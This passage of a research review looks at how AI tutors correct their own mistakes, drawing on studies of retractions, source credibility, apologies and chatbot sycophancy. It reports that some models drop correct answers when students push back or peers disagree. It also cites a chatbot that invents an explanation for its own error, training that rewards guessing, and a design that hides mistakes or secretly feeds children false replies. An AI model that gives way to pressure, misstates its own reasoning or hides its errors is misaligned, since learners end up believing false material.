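| Contained the complete false claim | 85 | 92 |
| Endorsed it | 22 | 14 |
| Contained it without rejecting it | 70 | 74 |

Recycling made the false claim appear 7.3 percentage points more often but lowered endorsement by 8.3 points. The models tended to report that some people make the claim instead of stating it as fact. In one case, the writers presented Houston as a possible location for a NASA briefing that took place in Washington. Liu then replaced such details in the recycled articles with vaguer wording, but the next articles repeated the false claims about as often because the outside accounts still contained them.

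The increase was small, and one of the four models produced six of the seven extra articles. The writers also received three false accounts for every true one, so nearly every article would have contained the claim anyway. No people read the articles, so the experiment measured what AI systems write, not what people believe. The results do suggest how a student could encounter the 3% misreading again in a cautious form, such as "some researchers interpret p = 0.03 as a 3% chance that the null hypothesis is true". If she has forgotten the correction, that sentence could seem to confirm the misreading.

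### Testing the corrected point again

A tutor could counter forgetting by returning to the corrected point at intervals. A few days after the refutation, it might ask, "A trial of a sleeping pill ended with p = 0.04. How sure can we be that the pill works?" The question doesn't mention the error, so the student has to recall the correct explanation herself. Psychologists have long found that people remember something longer if they recall it at intervals than if they reread it. If she answers "96%", the tutor has caught the error's return before the exam and can explain again.

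The tutor should always say whether the student's answer is right, since tests without feedback can leave people with wrong answers. The first question should probably come within a week of the correction, before its effect has weakened much, and later ones at longer intervals. The questions should use new cases, because a student who has memorised a definition may still misread the next trial.

No published study appears to have tested this with an error that an AI tutor made and corrected. The nearest experiments repeated the correction instead of testing people on it. In *Will Spacing Retractions Modulate the Continued Influence Effect?*, a Purdue University thesis, two retractions worked no better than one, but three worked better. Spacing out the three did not help further. Spacing therefore may not help here, although rereading a retraction requires much less of a student than answering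 a question about a new drug trial.

Testing whether recalling a correction helps more than rereading it would take two more groups in the five-group experiment on p-values. Both would receive the refutation. One would then answer a new question 3, 7 and 14 days later and see the right answer each time, while the other would reread the refutation on the same days. If the students who answered questions did better on the main quiz at three weeks, the benefit would have come from recalling the correction and not just from seeing it again.

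## Who makes the correction

An AI tutor might tell a student that p = 0.03 means a 3% chance that the null hypothesis is true. The tutor, her teacher or a second chatbot could then correct the error in the same words, but she might not find all three equally convincing. Her reaction depends on source credibility, which is how able and willing to tell the truth she thinks a source is. She has to judge both the source that made the error and the one that corrects it.

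In *Relative source credibility affects the continued influence effect*, Schaper and Bayen (2025) ran two experiments, with 151 and 146 participants. People read a news report in which one source made a claim and another retracted it, and each source was either credible or not. A control group saw neither the claim nor the retraction. When the first source was more credible, readers relied on the claim more than the control group did, by over 0.8 standard deviations. When the retractor was more credible, no influence remained. When the two were equally credible, an influence of more than half a standard deviation remained in the second experiment.

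In both experiments in *The Role of Situation Models in the Continued Influence Effect* (Hey, 2026), a credible retractor weakened the false claim by about as much whether or not the claim's original source was credible. If a student trusts her teacher more than her tutor, the teacher's correction might therefore leave little of the 3% reading behind. A tutor that corrects itself is closer to the case of equal credibility, though readers in these experiments always heard the claim and the retraction from two different people.

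### Honesty or expertise

A credible source is both honest and knowledgeable, and researchers have tested which matters more in someone who corrects an error. Guillory and Geraci (2013) told people that a politician had been seen taking a bribe, then had different people deny it. Retractions from more trustworthy sources worked better, but those from more expert sources did not.

Ecker and Antonio (2021), in *Can you believe it?*, repeated the test with 53 students and six news stories, including one that blamed a mining company for poisoning a river. They scored students' reliance on the false claim from 0 to 10. Without a retraction the average was 5.31, and with one it was:

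| Source of the retraction | Less expert | More expert |
|---|---|---|
| Less trustworthy | 5.04 | 5.19 |
| More trustworthy | 4.37 | 4.33 |

A trustworthy source lowered reliance by almost a point, and expertise made no detectable difference. But in a second experiment, 68 students had to rate the credibility of every message as they read, and neither kind of retraction reduced reliance on the claim at all. Even the 23 students who gave the trustworthy retraction the highest credibility rating averaged 4.83 for reliance, compared with 3.13 for stories that never contained the claim. Believing the person who corrects an error is evidently not always enough to stop people relying on it. Ecker and Antonio suspect that rating each message made the students unusually sceptical of the retractions, which gave no supporting arguments.

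Susmann and Wegener (2022), in *The independent effects of source expertise and trustworthiness on retraction believability*, object that the earlier studies did not test expertise fairly. In the bribery story, two of the three "expert" sources were the politician himself and his campaign manager, who both had a motive to deny it. They retested expertise with the warehouse fire story and 226 participants. A police investigator reported that there was no evidence of paint or gas cylinders in the storeroom. He had investigated either hundreds of fires or none, and in some versions he owned shares that would lose value if the company was at fault. Participants believed the experienced investigator more than the inexperienced one, and believed less in the paint and gas afterwards, but only when he owned no shares. A second study, with 353 people, found much the same.

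Expertise and trustworthiness may also work best together. In *Vaccination against misinformation*, people who had not been warned in advance found the false claim more believable than its retraction when the retractor had only one of these qualities. When the retractor had both, they found the claim and the retraction about equally believable.

An AI tutor has no financial stake in a drug company, so by this reasoning its expertise should matter when it corrects a mistake about p-values. Its trustworthiness is harder to judge. People who doubt a retraction mostly suspect a cover-up, and a chatbot has little to hide. But it may change its answer just because the student disagrees, and then its knowledge of statistics does not guarantee that the correction is true.

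### Discrediting the source of the error

Instead of explaining the p-value, a teacher could tell the class that the chatbot is a poor guide to statistics. Ecker, Prike and colleagues (2024), in *Don't believe them! Reducing misinformation influence through source discreditation*, tested this approach on 292 Americans. Each read five invented news articles, including one in which a health researcher said that a blood-pressure drug called Cendexyl also relieved menopause symptoms. A gynaecologist then said that the claim was false, that the researcher had not disclosed funding from the drug's maker, or both. Participants rated statements about matters such as whether health insurance should cover the drug, and Ecker's team converted the ratings into a score from 0 to 10.

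| What the article contained | Reliance on the false claim | Share of its influence removed |
|---|---|---|
| The claim alone | 6.87 | 0% |
| The claim, with its source discredited | 5.17 | 62% |
| The claim, corrected | 4.62 | 82% |
| The claim, corrected and with its source discredited | 4.17 | 98% |
| No false claim | 4.11 | – |

Discrediting the source worked fairly well by itself and also made the correction more effective. Connor Desai and Reimers, by contrast, found that explaining that a claim had been a lie or a mistake made no difference. Ecker and colleagues may have got a better result because they gave readers a specific reason to distrust the source on the subject of the claim. They also told readers to disregard the claim, so part of the 62% may come from that instruction.

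The effect may not last. Participants answered within minutes, but in the waterworks experiment, learning that a source was unreliable only after reading its claim made no difference 45 minutes later. An earlier experiment in Hey's dissertation tested people immediately and found that learning this afterward did have an effect. A student who hears today that her chatbot is unreliable may still use the 3% reading next week.

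A tutor is more likely to have a poor record than a conflict of interest. In a second experiment, with 564 people, Ecker and colleagues attributed the claim to either a person or a media outlet, and some articles said that this source had a history of false claims. This disclosure removed about 70% of the claim's influence when the source was a person and 58% when it was an outlet. The researchers suggest that people hold outlets to a lower standard because they publish so much. Chatbots also produce a lot of text, so students might excuse their record in the same way, though the experiment did not test chatbots.

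Discrediting a source also makes people less willing to believe its new claims. Participants' average rating of how far they would believe such claims fell from 5.86 to 4.10 for a person with a poor record and from 5.89 to 4.63 for an outlet. This loss of trust is sensible if the source is unreliable, but it would also weaken any true correction that the tutor made later.

### A tutor that corrects itself

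People usually prefer not to admit mistakes, so an admission seems more believable than an accusation from a rival. In the studies Walter and Tukachinsky pooled, corrections worked better when they came from the source of the error, which fits this argument. But Connor Desai and Reimers suggested that admitting an error may make people doubt whatever the source says next.

In Sen and Lee's experiment, a chatbot named Drew gave participants a false health tip, and then either Drew, a web page, or a second chatbot named Dr. Kerry corrected it. The source of the correction had little effect on belief, but participants rated Drew's trustworthiness at 5.59 out of 7 when it corrected itself, compared with 4.76 when the web page corrected it and 4.79 when Dr. Kerry did. Ratings of Drew's expertise followed the same pattern. Some of the people Drew corrected took its admission as a sign of honesty,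 while one participant in the Dr. Kerry group decided that Drew had been friendly to hide that it wanted to lie.

Sen and Lee conclude that self-correction is the only one of the three methods that does not damage a chatbot's credibility. Their experiment doesn't quite show this, because they measured trust only after the correction and had no group whose chatbot made no mistake. Self-correction may have reduced trust in Drew, but by less than a correction by someone else. A few participants said their trust had not fully recovered. The study also covered only one mistake, and Sen and Lee cite research on robots in which no apology, explanation or promise fully restored trust after repeated failures.

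Higher trust is also not always better. If a tutor often makes mistakes about statistics, a student is safer trusting it less, so an outside correction that lowers her trust helps her. A stronger bond between user and chatbot is not always better either. Among people whom Drew corrected, those who had told it more about themselves changed their minds more (a correlation of 0.38), but there was no such link in the other groups. Sen and Lee suggest that chatbots should build rapport before they need to correct anything. But they also cite evidence that a social connection makes people more susceptible to a chatbot's misinformation, so rapport could make its errors more persuasive as well as its corrections.

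### Apologies and explanations

A tutor that corrects itself will often apologise too. In *Who's Sorry Now* (Ashktorab, Buccella and colleagues, 2025), 162 people compared apologies in imagined conversations between a chatbot and a user. One kind was only "I'm sorry", another explained the mistake, and a third acknowledged the trouble it might have caused. Each came with the same successful repair. People generally preferred an explanation, for example that the chatbot had given the wrong booking time because it overlooked a time difference. They had no clear preference when the chatbot had invented a reference to a scientific paper.

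Participants also said they would trust the chatbot's next answer less after the invented reference than after the wrong booking time. The explanations may be part of the reason. The booking error was explained as an overlooked time difference, which is a specific slip. The invented reference was explained by the chatbot generating text from patterns without checking it, which is equally true of its next answer. "I hallucinated that" gives a student the same general reason for doubt. However, participants were judging someone else's conversation, and the two mistakes differed in more than their explanations, so the study is only weak evidence of what a learner would believe.

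A chatbot's explanation of its error may itself be false. Erdal (2025), in *I thought having a robot would make my life easier mister*, studied 24 real conversations in which users confronted a chatbot about an obvious error. In one, ChatGPT repeatedly gave a user the wrong link to a laptop's support page, then said that the link might have changed "since I last checked", although it had not checked anything. Erdal calls this "performative accountability", because the reply is phrased as an explanation to match the user's complaint, but the model has no record of why it produced the earlier answer. An AI tutor that tells a student it "misread the question" may be doing the same, and the student can't check that claim the way she can check what the tutor says about p-values.

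### A teacher or a chatbot

Only one of the experiments so far compared corrections from a human teacher and a chatbot, and it dealt with learners' own errors. Soyoof, Reynolds and colleagues (2026), in *From teachers to chatbots*, randomly assigned 40 Iranian learners of English to receive feedback on their use of "a" and "the" from a teacher or from ChatGPT over four sessions. Both groups' feedback was scaffolded, meaning it began with hints and became more direct if needed. The teacher's group did significantly better on both the immediate and the later test.

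In interviews, learners said they trusted the teacher more and valued the personal emotional and technical support. Soyoof and colleagues attribute the better results to this trust. This is plausible, but the experiment did not vary trust separately, and the teachers may simply have given better feedback. With only about 20 learners in each group, a difference has to be large to reach significance, so the teacher's real advantage may also be smaller than measured.

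A teacher who corrects a tutor's error has another advantage, which this experiment did not test. Her statement is independent evidence, unlike the tutor's own retraction.

### "You're right, I apologise"

The corrections in these experiments were all accurate. An AI tutor can also withdraw a statement that was right, often because a user has objected.

*Sycophancy is an Educational Safety Risk* (2026) gives an example in which GPT-5.2, acting as a tutor, corrected a student but dropped the correction as soon as the student cited "notes". In the parallel example, Claude 4.5 acknowledged the student's source but stuck to the standard account. Students can also sway a model without objecting. In *Check My Work?* (2025), GPT-4.1-nano was up to 15% more accurate when the student mentioned the right answer and correspondingly less accurate when the student mentioned a wrong one. More capable models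 were affected less.

The reliability of a model's retraction depends on how often the model abandons right answers and how often it corrects wrong ones. In *No Usable Linear "Capitulation Direction" in Two Small LLMs* (2026), two small models received the same kinds of objection to right and wrong answers. They switched from right to wrong about 42% of the time and from wrong to right about 13% of the time. *A Capitulation Direction Emerges With Scale and Is Causally Load-Bearing* (2026) found that this imbalance shrinks as models grow. The smallest models were three to five times as likely to abandon a right answer as to correct a wrong one. Models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model, did both about equally often. A model with 14 billion abandoned right answers 0.7 times as often as it corrected wrong ones, though the estimates for corrections are imprecise.

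Pressure can also come from a group. Qu, Fu and Hu (2026), in *Easier to Mislead Than to Correct*, had four models of 7 to 9 billion parameters answer a question, showed them the answers of six simulated peers, and asked again. The models gave up 15.6% of their right answers when the peers were divided and 62.9% when all six agreed on the same wrong answer. When all six agreed on the right answer, the share of wrong answers that the models corrected rose less, from 32.7% to 51.5%.

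Qu and colleagues point out that the questions a model first gets wrong are probably harder, which explains part of the difference. The peers also gave answers without reasons, which may be enough to make a model doubt a right answer but not to help it solve a problem it got wrong. The four models varied widely. When the peers unanimously gave a wrong answer, one model abandoned 95.5% of its right answers and another abandoned 18.4%. Asking the models to reason step by step or reflect did not reliably fix this.

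Commercial tutors generally run on much larger models, which also differ in how they respond to objections. Huang and Zhang (2026), in *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy*, replayed about 760,000 exchanges with eleven leading models, each with and without the user's objection, to isolate the objection's effect. One model worked the problem out again and corrected itself, while another abandoned right answers without showing any work. A single figure for how often a model changes its answer would hide this difference. The models most affected by a plain challenge were not generally the ones most affected when the user asserted the opposite answer.

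### What a retraction tells the student

Even a tutor that repairs errors more readily than it drops right answers can make mostly false retractions, because most of what it says is right. Suppose the student questions 100 of its explanations, of which 90 are right and 10 are wrong, and the tutor sometimes reverses itself. The share of its reversals that replace a right answer with a wrong one depends on how readily it gives up right answers compared with repairing wrong ones:

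| Chance of dropping a right answer, relative to the chance of repairing a wrong one | Share of reversals that are false |
|---|---|
| 3 times as high | 96% |
| Equal | 90% |
| 0.7 times as high | 86% |
| 0.1 times as high | 47% |

In the second row, a retraction should leave her 90% sure of the explanation, as she would have been without it. In the top row, it should make her surer that the tutor was right the first time. The reasoning is the same as for the 1,000 drug trials, where the meaning of a significant result depended on how many of the drugs worked.

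The table assumes that she questions right and wrong explanations equally often, but she may mostly question the right ones. She readily accepts the 3% reading, whereas the correct definition seems roundabout and may conflict with her notes. If she objects to the correct definition and the tutor replies "You're right, I apologise", it has confirmed her mistake. *The Hidden Cost of Contextual Sycophancy* (2026) warns that students may defer to AI feedback without realising that it depends on what they said earlier.

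In *AI Hallucination from Students' Perspective*, Shoufan and Esmaeil (2026) asked 63 final-year computer engineering students about AI errors they had encountered. Some described models that contradicted themselves or kept apologising. One said that a model adopts a user's wrong solution because "it doesn't want to prove you wrong". Others described the opposite problem, in which models stuck to a wrong answer or got caught in a loop. Students therefore can't assume that a tutor is right because it sticks to its answer.

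Nearly half of the students' comments about spotting errors mentioned a check, and about 30% of those checks used the same model again. Some students repeated the question to see whether the answer changed, and others asked the model how confident it was. Challenging the model is a poor check, at least with small models, because the challenge can make it abandon a correct answer. Asking again in a new conversation avoids that, but a model may repeat its mistake, as GPT-4 did for student after student in the Munich exam.

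Being sure of the right answer may not protect her either. In Kovach, Martin and Tserenjigmid (2026), *Learning from an Unknown DGP*, 377 Americans estimated the chance that a person in a photograph was over 21, saw an AI's recommendation and could then revise their estimate. People changed their estimates most when they had been nearly certain and the AI contradicted them. Under Bayes' theorem, evidence of a fixed strength should change the estimates of people who are nearly certain less than those of people who are unsure. Evidence that favours the other answer by 3 to 1 should take someone from 50% to 25%, but someone who is 95% sure only to 86%. However, guessing an age from a photograph involves little reasoning, and understanding the coin tosses protects a student better than just feeling certain.

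Leftover influence is usually harmful, but it helps the student when the retraction is false, as when the tutor withdraws the correct definition. If she learns that the tutor gives way under pressure, she is right to discount its retractions, but she will then be slower to accept a true one. When the tutor later withdraws the 3% reading, she can't tell from the apology whether the retraction is true, but she does know whether she objected first and whether the tutor gave an argument she can check.

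## What an AI tutor should do when it finds that it was wrong

The statistics student has more reason to believe a retraction if the tutor found the error itself and not because she objected. A tutor that has found that p = 0.03 doesn't mean a 3% chance that the null hypothesis is true could then go through seven steps:

1. Check that the earlier statement really was wrong.
2. Tell the student plainly.
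3. Refute the error and give the right account.
4. Trace what she built on it.
5. Test her with a question that needs the corrected idea.
6. Return to the point later.
7. Reach students who have left the conversation, and their teacher.

Nobody appears to have tested the whole procedure, and the evidence for the separate steps ranges from large meta-analyses to none. *GenAI and misinformation in education* (Fulsher, Pagkratidou and Kendeou, 2025) reviewed 20 studies, most of which examined what chatbots produced and did not measure what students learned.

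### Checking before retracting

Language models often fail to take back a wrong answer even when they have the knowledge to recognise it. In *When Do LLMs Admit Their Mistakes?*, Yang and Jia (2025) gave three small models questions such as "Name a politician who was born in New York City". A model might answer Hillary Clinton, yet give a different birthplace when asked separately where she was born. Yang and Jia kept only the errors that a model's own answers contradicted, then let the model continue writing after each one. The models took back between 1.5% and 26% of these errors, depending on the model and question type.

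Yang and Jia traced models' failure to retract wrong answers to their internal representations. When a model gave a wrong answer, it usually represented that answer as true. When they altered the representation so that the model treated its answer as false, it retracted more than 70% of its answers in a test that included both right and wrong answers. Making a tutor more likely to back down would therefore also make it retract correct answers.

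Yang and Jia's results favour a separate check, in which a model answers the question afresh without seeing the tutor's earlier answer, though they did not study reasoning models, which often correct themselves while working through a problem. The checking model should not see the student's objection either. *Sycophancy is an Educational Safety Risk* gives examples of tutors giving way to students. Its good response to a student's technical jargon accepts that the jargon is valid but maintains that the answer is incomplete.

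We don't know how many errors a separate check would catch, because Yang and Jia selected errors that separate questions had already exposed. False alarms are also a problem. Suppose a tutor rechecks 1,000 of its messages, 20 of which are wrong, and the check flags 90% of the wrong messages and 5% of the right ones. It would flag 18 wrong messages and 49 right ones, so 73% of its flags would be false alarms.

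If a second, equally accurate check had to agree, about 16 errors and 2 or 3 sound explanations would still be flagged, and only 13% of the flags would be false alarms. This assumes that the two checks make their mistakes independently, which two copies of one model probably would not. A textbook, a calculation or a teacher would make a better second check. For the p-value, the tutor could use the coin tosses.

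### Telling her plainly

Admitting a mistake seems to hurt students' opinion of a tutor less than its designers might fear. In *Can a Robot Really Care About Me?* (2026), computer science students reported ten mistakes by their tutors, five in the human condition and five in the AI condition. The mistakes included setting a problem that was too easy and marking a right answer wrong. Students thought less of a tutor when they noticed a mistake, but they usually played it down, especially if the tutor acknowledged and corrected it. Ten mistakes are too few to show how much acknowledging and correcting them helps. Students who play down a tutor's mistake might also pay less attention to the correction, but the study did not test this.

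Some designers have chosen the opposite approach. *Micro Language Models Enable Instant Responses* (2026) includes instructions for a model that continues a reply whose opening may be faulty. The model should move on to the right answer with one short, polite sentence, avoid words such as "wrong", and leave the mistake unexplained. If the opening is absurd, the model should treat it as a deliberate joke. This may suit casual conversation, but a student who had believed the opening would have to notice for herself that the rest contradicted it.

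The tutor should also avoid promising that the mistake won't happen again. According to *WSM-Aware HRI* (2026), a review of research on how robots recover from failures, people's trust drops more sharply when a robot breaks a promise than when it has offered a simpler repair. A chatbot has no basis for such a promise, because correcting itself in one conversation does not normally change the model. Yet one of Sen and Lee's participants took the correction as a sign that the chatbot "learns and updates his sources". Shoufan and Esmaeil warn that a chatbot's apology and revised answer can give students the illusion that it has learned.

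In its *Generative AI* product safety standards for England, updated in January 2026, the UK Department for Education asks developers to avoid I-statements such as "I think" because these can imply that a product has a personality. "Monday's explanation was wrong" fits that rule better than "I was wrong". However, nobody appears to have tested whether an impersonal correction earns as much trust as the personal admission in Sen and Lee's experiment.

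### Refuting the error and tracing its consequences

The refutation has the strongest evidence of any step. That evidence comes from meta-analyses of refutation texts, which mostly covered misconceptions that readers already had.

The Department for Education also expects tutoring products to start with hints and show a full solution only after a learner has made a genuine attempt. A refutation, however, gives the correct explanation immediately. Developers could reconcile the two by having the tutor correct the definition in full and leave the student to redo her exercises.

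The idea that a tutor should trace what a learner concluded from its error is mostly a reasonable guess. Readers in Johnson and Seifert's study kept drawing new conclusions from a claim after it was corrected, and people in the experiment with suicide notes kept believing in scores that the researchers had withdrawn. These findings explain why the learner's conclusions need attention, but no experiment appears to have tested whether going through them one by one helps.

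The tutor should first check the answers it has already marked. If it marked a student correct for writing that p = 0.40 leaves a 60% chance that a drug works, that mark is a second error it has to correct. It can find these answers by searching its records, but it has to ask the student whether she repeated the mistake elsewhere, such as in an essay or a conversation with a relative.

### Testing her and coming back

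The tutor should then ask the student about a case she hasn't seen. In the LearnLM trial in British schools, pupils similarly retried the question they had got wrong and, if they failed again, tried a new one on the same topic. *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* reports that 95.4% of pupils tutored by LearnLM resolved their misconception in this way, compared with 86.8% of those who read a prewritten hint. Every group took the same follow-up questions, so the trial supports tutoring over hints but can't show how much the questions helped.

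Asher and colleagues found that errors people had worked through to a right answer were associated with better learning and motivation than errors they left unresolved. This is a correlation, and the errors were people's own, not an AI's. The case for asking the learner questions at intervals afterwards rests on general research about memory. The Department for Education's standards allow products to remember what learners have written if it is directly relevant to supporting their learning, so the standards would not prevent a tutor from returning to the point.

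### A sample exchange

Suppose that the tutor gave the student the 3% reading on Monday, and that its checks have confirmed the error by Wednesday, when she returns to ask about confidence intervals. The tutor starts with the refutation from earlier, opening with "Monday's explanation" instead of "I told you", and adds:

"Six of your exercises used the false rule, and their ticks were wrong too. Have you used the rule anywhere else?"

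The student replies that she told her aunt the drug was 97% certain to work. The tutor explains that the 97% came from the same mistake. It suggests she tell her aunt that the figure was wrong, that the trial is some evidence for the drug but its p-value can't show how likely the drug is to work, and that her aunt should talk to her doctor before deciding anything.

The tutor then asks, "A trial of a hay-fever spray ended with p = 0.20. How sure can we be that the spray works?" The student answers, "Not completely, maybe 80%."

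She has accepted the correction but is still using the rule. If the tutor had asked whether she understood, she would probably have said yes. The tutor tells her that 80% comes from the old rule again and works through the example of the 1,000 drugs with her until she sees that her confidence in any one drug should depend on how many of them work to begin with.

The tutor tries another case, a trial of a magnetic bracelet for back pain with a result of p = 0.03. This time she says she would want to know whether there was any reason to expect the bracelet to work, and that she can't judge how sure to be from 0.03 alone. She redoes the six exercises. The tutor schedules a new question for the following week, then moves on to confidence intervals.

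### Students who have left the conversation

The student in this example came back, but others may never return or may use the tutor only before exams. By the invented scores used earlier, 100 misled students lose 455 points in total if only 15 of them find out about the error. If a message reached 50 of the other 85 and worked as well as the other corrections, it would save 150 points, about a third of the total.

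No experiment appears to have tested corrections sent to a whole class, so nobody knows how many students would read them. A mistaken correction would also do more damage there than in a single conversation, because it would teach everyone who received it that a true explanation was false. A person should therefore read each correction before it goes out. This need not be much work if the tutor has made the same mistake with many students, because one check would cover them all.

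The teacher needs to know what the tutor claimed, which students saw it, and how they answered the follow-up question, but she does not need the students' full conversations. With that information, she could decide whether to spend ten minutes on p-values in the next lecture, which would also reach students who ignored the message or heard the 3% reading from a friend.

### Small slips

If a student meets 20 or 30 errors in a term, as she might with the college chatbots, asking three follow-up questions about each would add 60 to 90 questions, many of them about minor points. The research on robots also suggests that apologies lose their effect when repeated, so if a tutor apologised for every misplaced comma, its apology might do little when it had to withdraw the 3% reading.

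However, a beginner can't always tell a small mistake from a serious one, and admitting small errors may do a chatbot no harm. Sen and Lee cite an experiment by Bluvstein and colleagues in which people found agents that corrected their own errors more capable than agents that made none. One of Sen and Lee's participants thought a small amount of misinformation made the chatbot "feel more real".

An AI tutor could reasonably decide how much correction an error needs by asking whether a student who believed it would later get something else wrong. GPT-4's rounding of 0.3021 euros to 30 cents would not lead to other mistakes, so a brief visible note would be enough. Its explanation that a yes-or-no variable counted a household's children needs the full correction, because students would misread the whole regression. The size of the error is a poor guide, since one missing zero can change p =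 0.03 to p = 0.3 and make a significant result look nonsignificant. The tutor can't foresee every use of a statement, so it should give doubtful cases the full correction.

### Telling her or letting her find it

Asher and colleagues argue that learners should use feedback to search actively for errors and their causes. A tutor could apply this to its own mistake by asking the student to find what was wrong with Monday's explanation. In *When AI Is Wrong on Purpose* (2026), researchers tried something similar with programming students. They put small, realistic bugs into AI-written code and gave students feedback on them, so that students would practise reviewing code instead of accepting it. Programming suits this method because students can run the code and see it fail.

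In *How Children Design and Reason about Trustworthy AI Chatbots*, Ozturk, Rajapaksha and colleagues (2026) held workshops in which 115 learners aged 8 to 18 built their own chatbots. A language model graded each child's instructions to the chatbot for clarity, specificity and coherence. If any grade was low, the system rewrote the chatbot's reply to be fluent but materially wrong. The interface did not show that this was happening, and the children could not turn it off. The false replies stopped once a child's instructions were good enough.

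The middle and high school students surveyed before and after the workshops felt they understood AI hallucinations better afterward. The false replies may not be the reason, since the workshops also taught students to detect hallucinations and there was no comparison group. The surveys also measured how much students thought they understood, not how many errors they could spot.

The design may also have led children to believe, wrongly, that clear instructions stop a chatbot from making things up. Well-instructed chatbots make mistakes too. One student added a rule telling the chatbot to double-check its information and reported that this "helped a lot", but the rule may simply have raised the grade of the instructions and switched off the hidden rewriting.

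Letting a beginner search for the error unaided looks even riskier, because Li's learners reported so few of the errors planted in their chatbot. The Department for Education also expects products not to deceive or mislead users, which is hard to reconcile with a tutor that detects a false explanation and doesn't tell the learner. Asher and colleagues expect even guided searching to bring little benefit to learners who are so far behind that the guiding questions overwhelm them.

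The tutor could instead tell her at once that Monday's explanation contains a false sentence, ask her to find it, and give the answer after a few attempts. She would get the practice without continuing to believe the error. This compromise is a guess, and it suits a student who already knows what the null hypothesis is. If a student doesn't, the tutor should go straight to the refutation.

### How often to admit doubt

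A tutor could also try to limit the damage beforehand by admitting when it is unsure. Wineburg and Ziv (2025), in *AI Is Trained to Avoid These 3 Words*, argue that students need to see "I don't know" and that chatbots rarely model it. They cite OpenAI research which found that training gives a model the same score for "I don't know" as for a wrong answer. A guess that is right 30% of the time earns 0.3 points on average, while "I don't know" earns nothing, so a model learns to guess.

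The best evidence on what happens when a tutor expresses doubt is a 2026 study by Li and colleagues, which tested two changes to a chatbot that taught a science or mathematics topic. When the chatbot always expressed uncertainty, learners adopted fewer of its wrong answers, but the effects on their learning were mixed. Some learners stopped using the chatbot, and the team suggests that designers need to keep such learners engaged and make the expressions of doubt more credible. A less wordy chatbot helped learners detect errors that involved logical fallacies but did not lead them to consult other resources more. Like the team's 2025 study, this one was quasi-experimental.

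A tutor that hedges every reply doesn't help the student decide which ones to check. If 20 of 1,000 replies are wrong and the tutor hedges all of them, a hedged reply has a 2% chance of being wrong, which the student already knew. Suppose instead that it hedges 100 replies, including 15 of the 20 wrong ones. Then 15% of the hedged replies are wrong, compared with about 0.6% of the others, so she knows which replies to check.

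Selective doubt works only if the tutor can tell which of its answers are likely to be wrong. Yang and Jia's models usually represented their errors as true, so a tutor like them would state many of its worst mistakes with full confidence. Shorter replies don't require the tutor to recognize its errors, but they probably help most when an explanation contains a step that doesn't follow, and a one-line false definition of the p-value has no steps to check.

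Younger children may also see doubt as a bad sign. In the chatbot workshops, elementary and middle school students set their chatbots to sound more confident than high school students did, averaging 2.68 and 2.62 on a scale from 1 to 3, compared with 2.29. The groups attended different workshops, so age may not be the reason. One high school student noticed that a very confident and assertive chatbot refused correction, while one with medium settings accepted it. The student saw this as a strength of the second chatbot, but a chatbot that accepts correction so easily might also accept it when the user is wrong.

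### What teachers, providers and officials do now

Teachers mostly try to catch errors before students see them. Harvey, Koenecke and Kizilcec (2025), in *Don't Forget the Teachers*, interviewed 23 educators and staff at six education technology companies between November 2023 and February 2024. Ten educators had personally noticed a hallucination. Many used language models only for materials they could review first, and others taught students to check facts. The educators worried most about unsupervised use. One described pupils who pick up a misconception from ChatGPT at home and trust it because "the computer said it".

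The companies had similar safeguards. Some checked answers against other models or sources, and four of the six used language models to produce material that people reviewed in advance. Two let teachers read their students' chats, which would let a teacher find out who had been misled. None of the measures that Harvey and colleagues describe involved telling students that an answer they had already received was wrong.

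No AI tutor provider appears to have published a practice of telling learners about earlier errors. Two companies that sell general-purpose chatbots advertise tools for correcting wrong answers. Wonderchat's *Correction Flags* promises that once staff fix an answer, the next person to ask gets the better one. CrawlChat's *Answer correction* describes adding the right answer to the chatbot's knowledge base for future queries. Neither company mentions the people who already received the wrong answer.

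The closest example of a correction notice comes from a retailer's forum post, *AI Chatbot send new reaction to customer*. The retailer says its orders are distinctive enough for staff to spot customers who may have bought the wrong product on the chatbot's advice, and that staff then contact them directly. A student with a wrong idea about p-values has no order to trace, but a tutor could look for the error in her chat log.

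The Department for Education's standards would give an English school much of what it needs to write to a learner who was given a false answer. Under the standards, products should record prompts and responses, have a formal complaints mechanism, avoid "unjustified confidence" and alert staff when a pupil tries to reach harmful content. The standards do not require a provider to tell a learner, or her teacher, that an earlier answer was false. The department's training for school staff (Department for Education, 2025) covers the importance of checking what AI tools produce, which also applies only before anyone relies on it.

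In February 2026 the education secretary was asked in a parliamentary question about any assessment of how incorrect information from AI tutoring might affect children's attainment. Olivia Bailey, a junior education minister, replied on 3 March that the department was updating its standards and gathering evidence through trials of AI tutoring, but she did not cite any such assessment (Parallel Parliament, *Education*, 2026).
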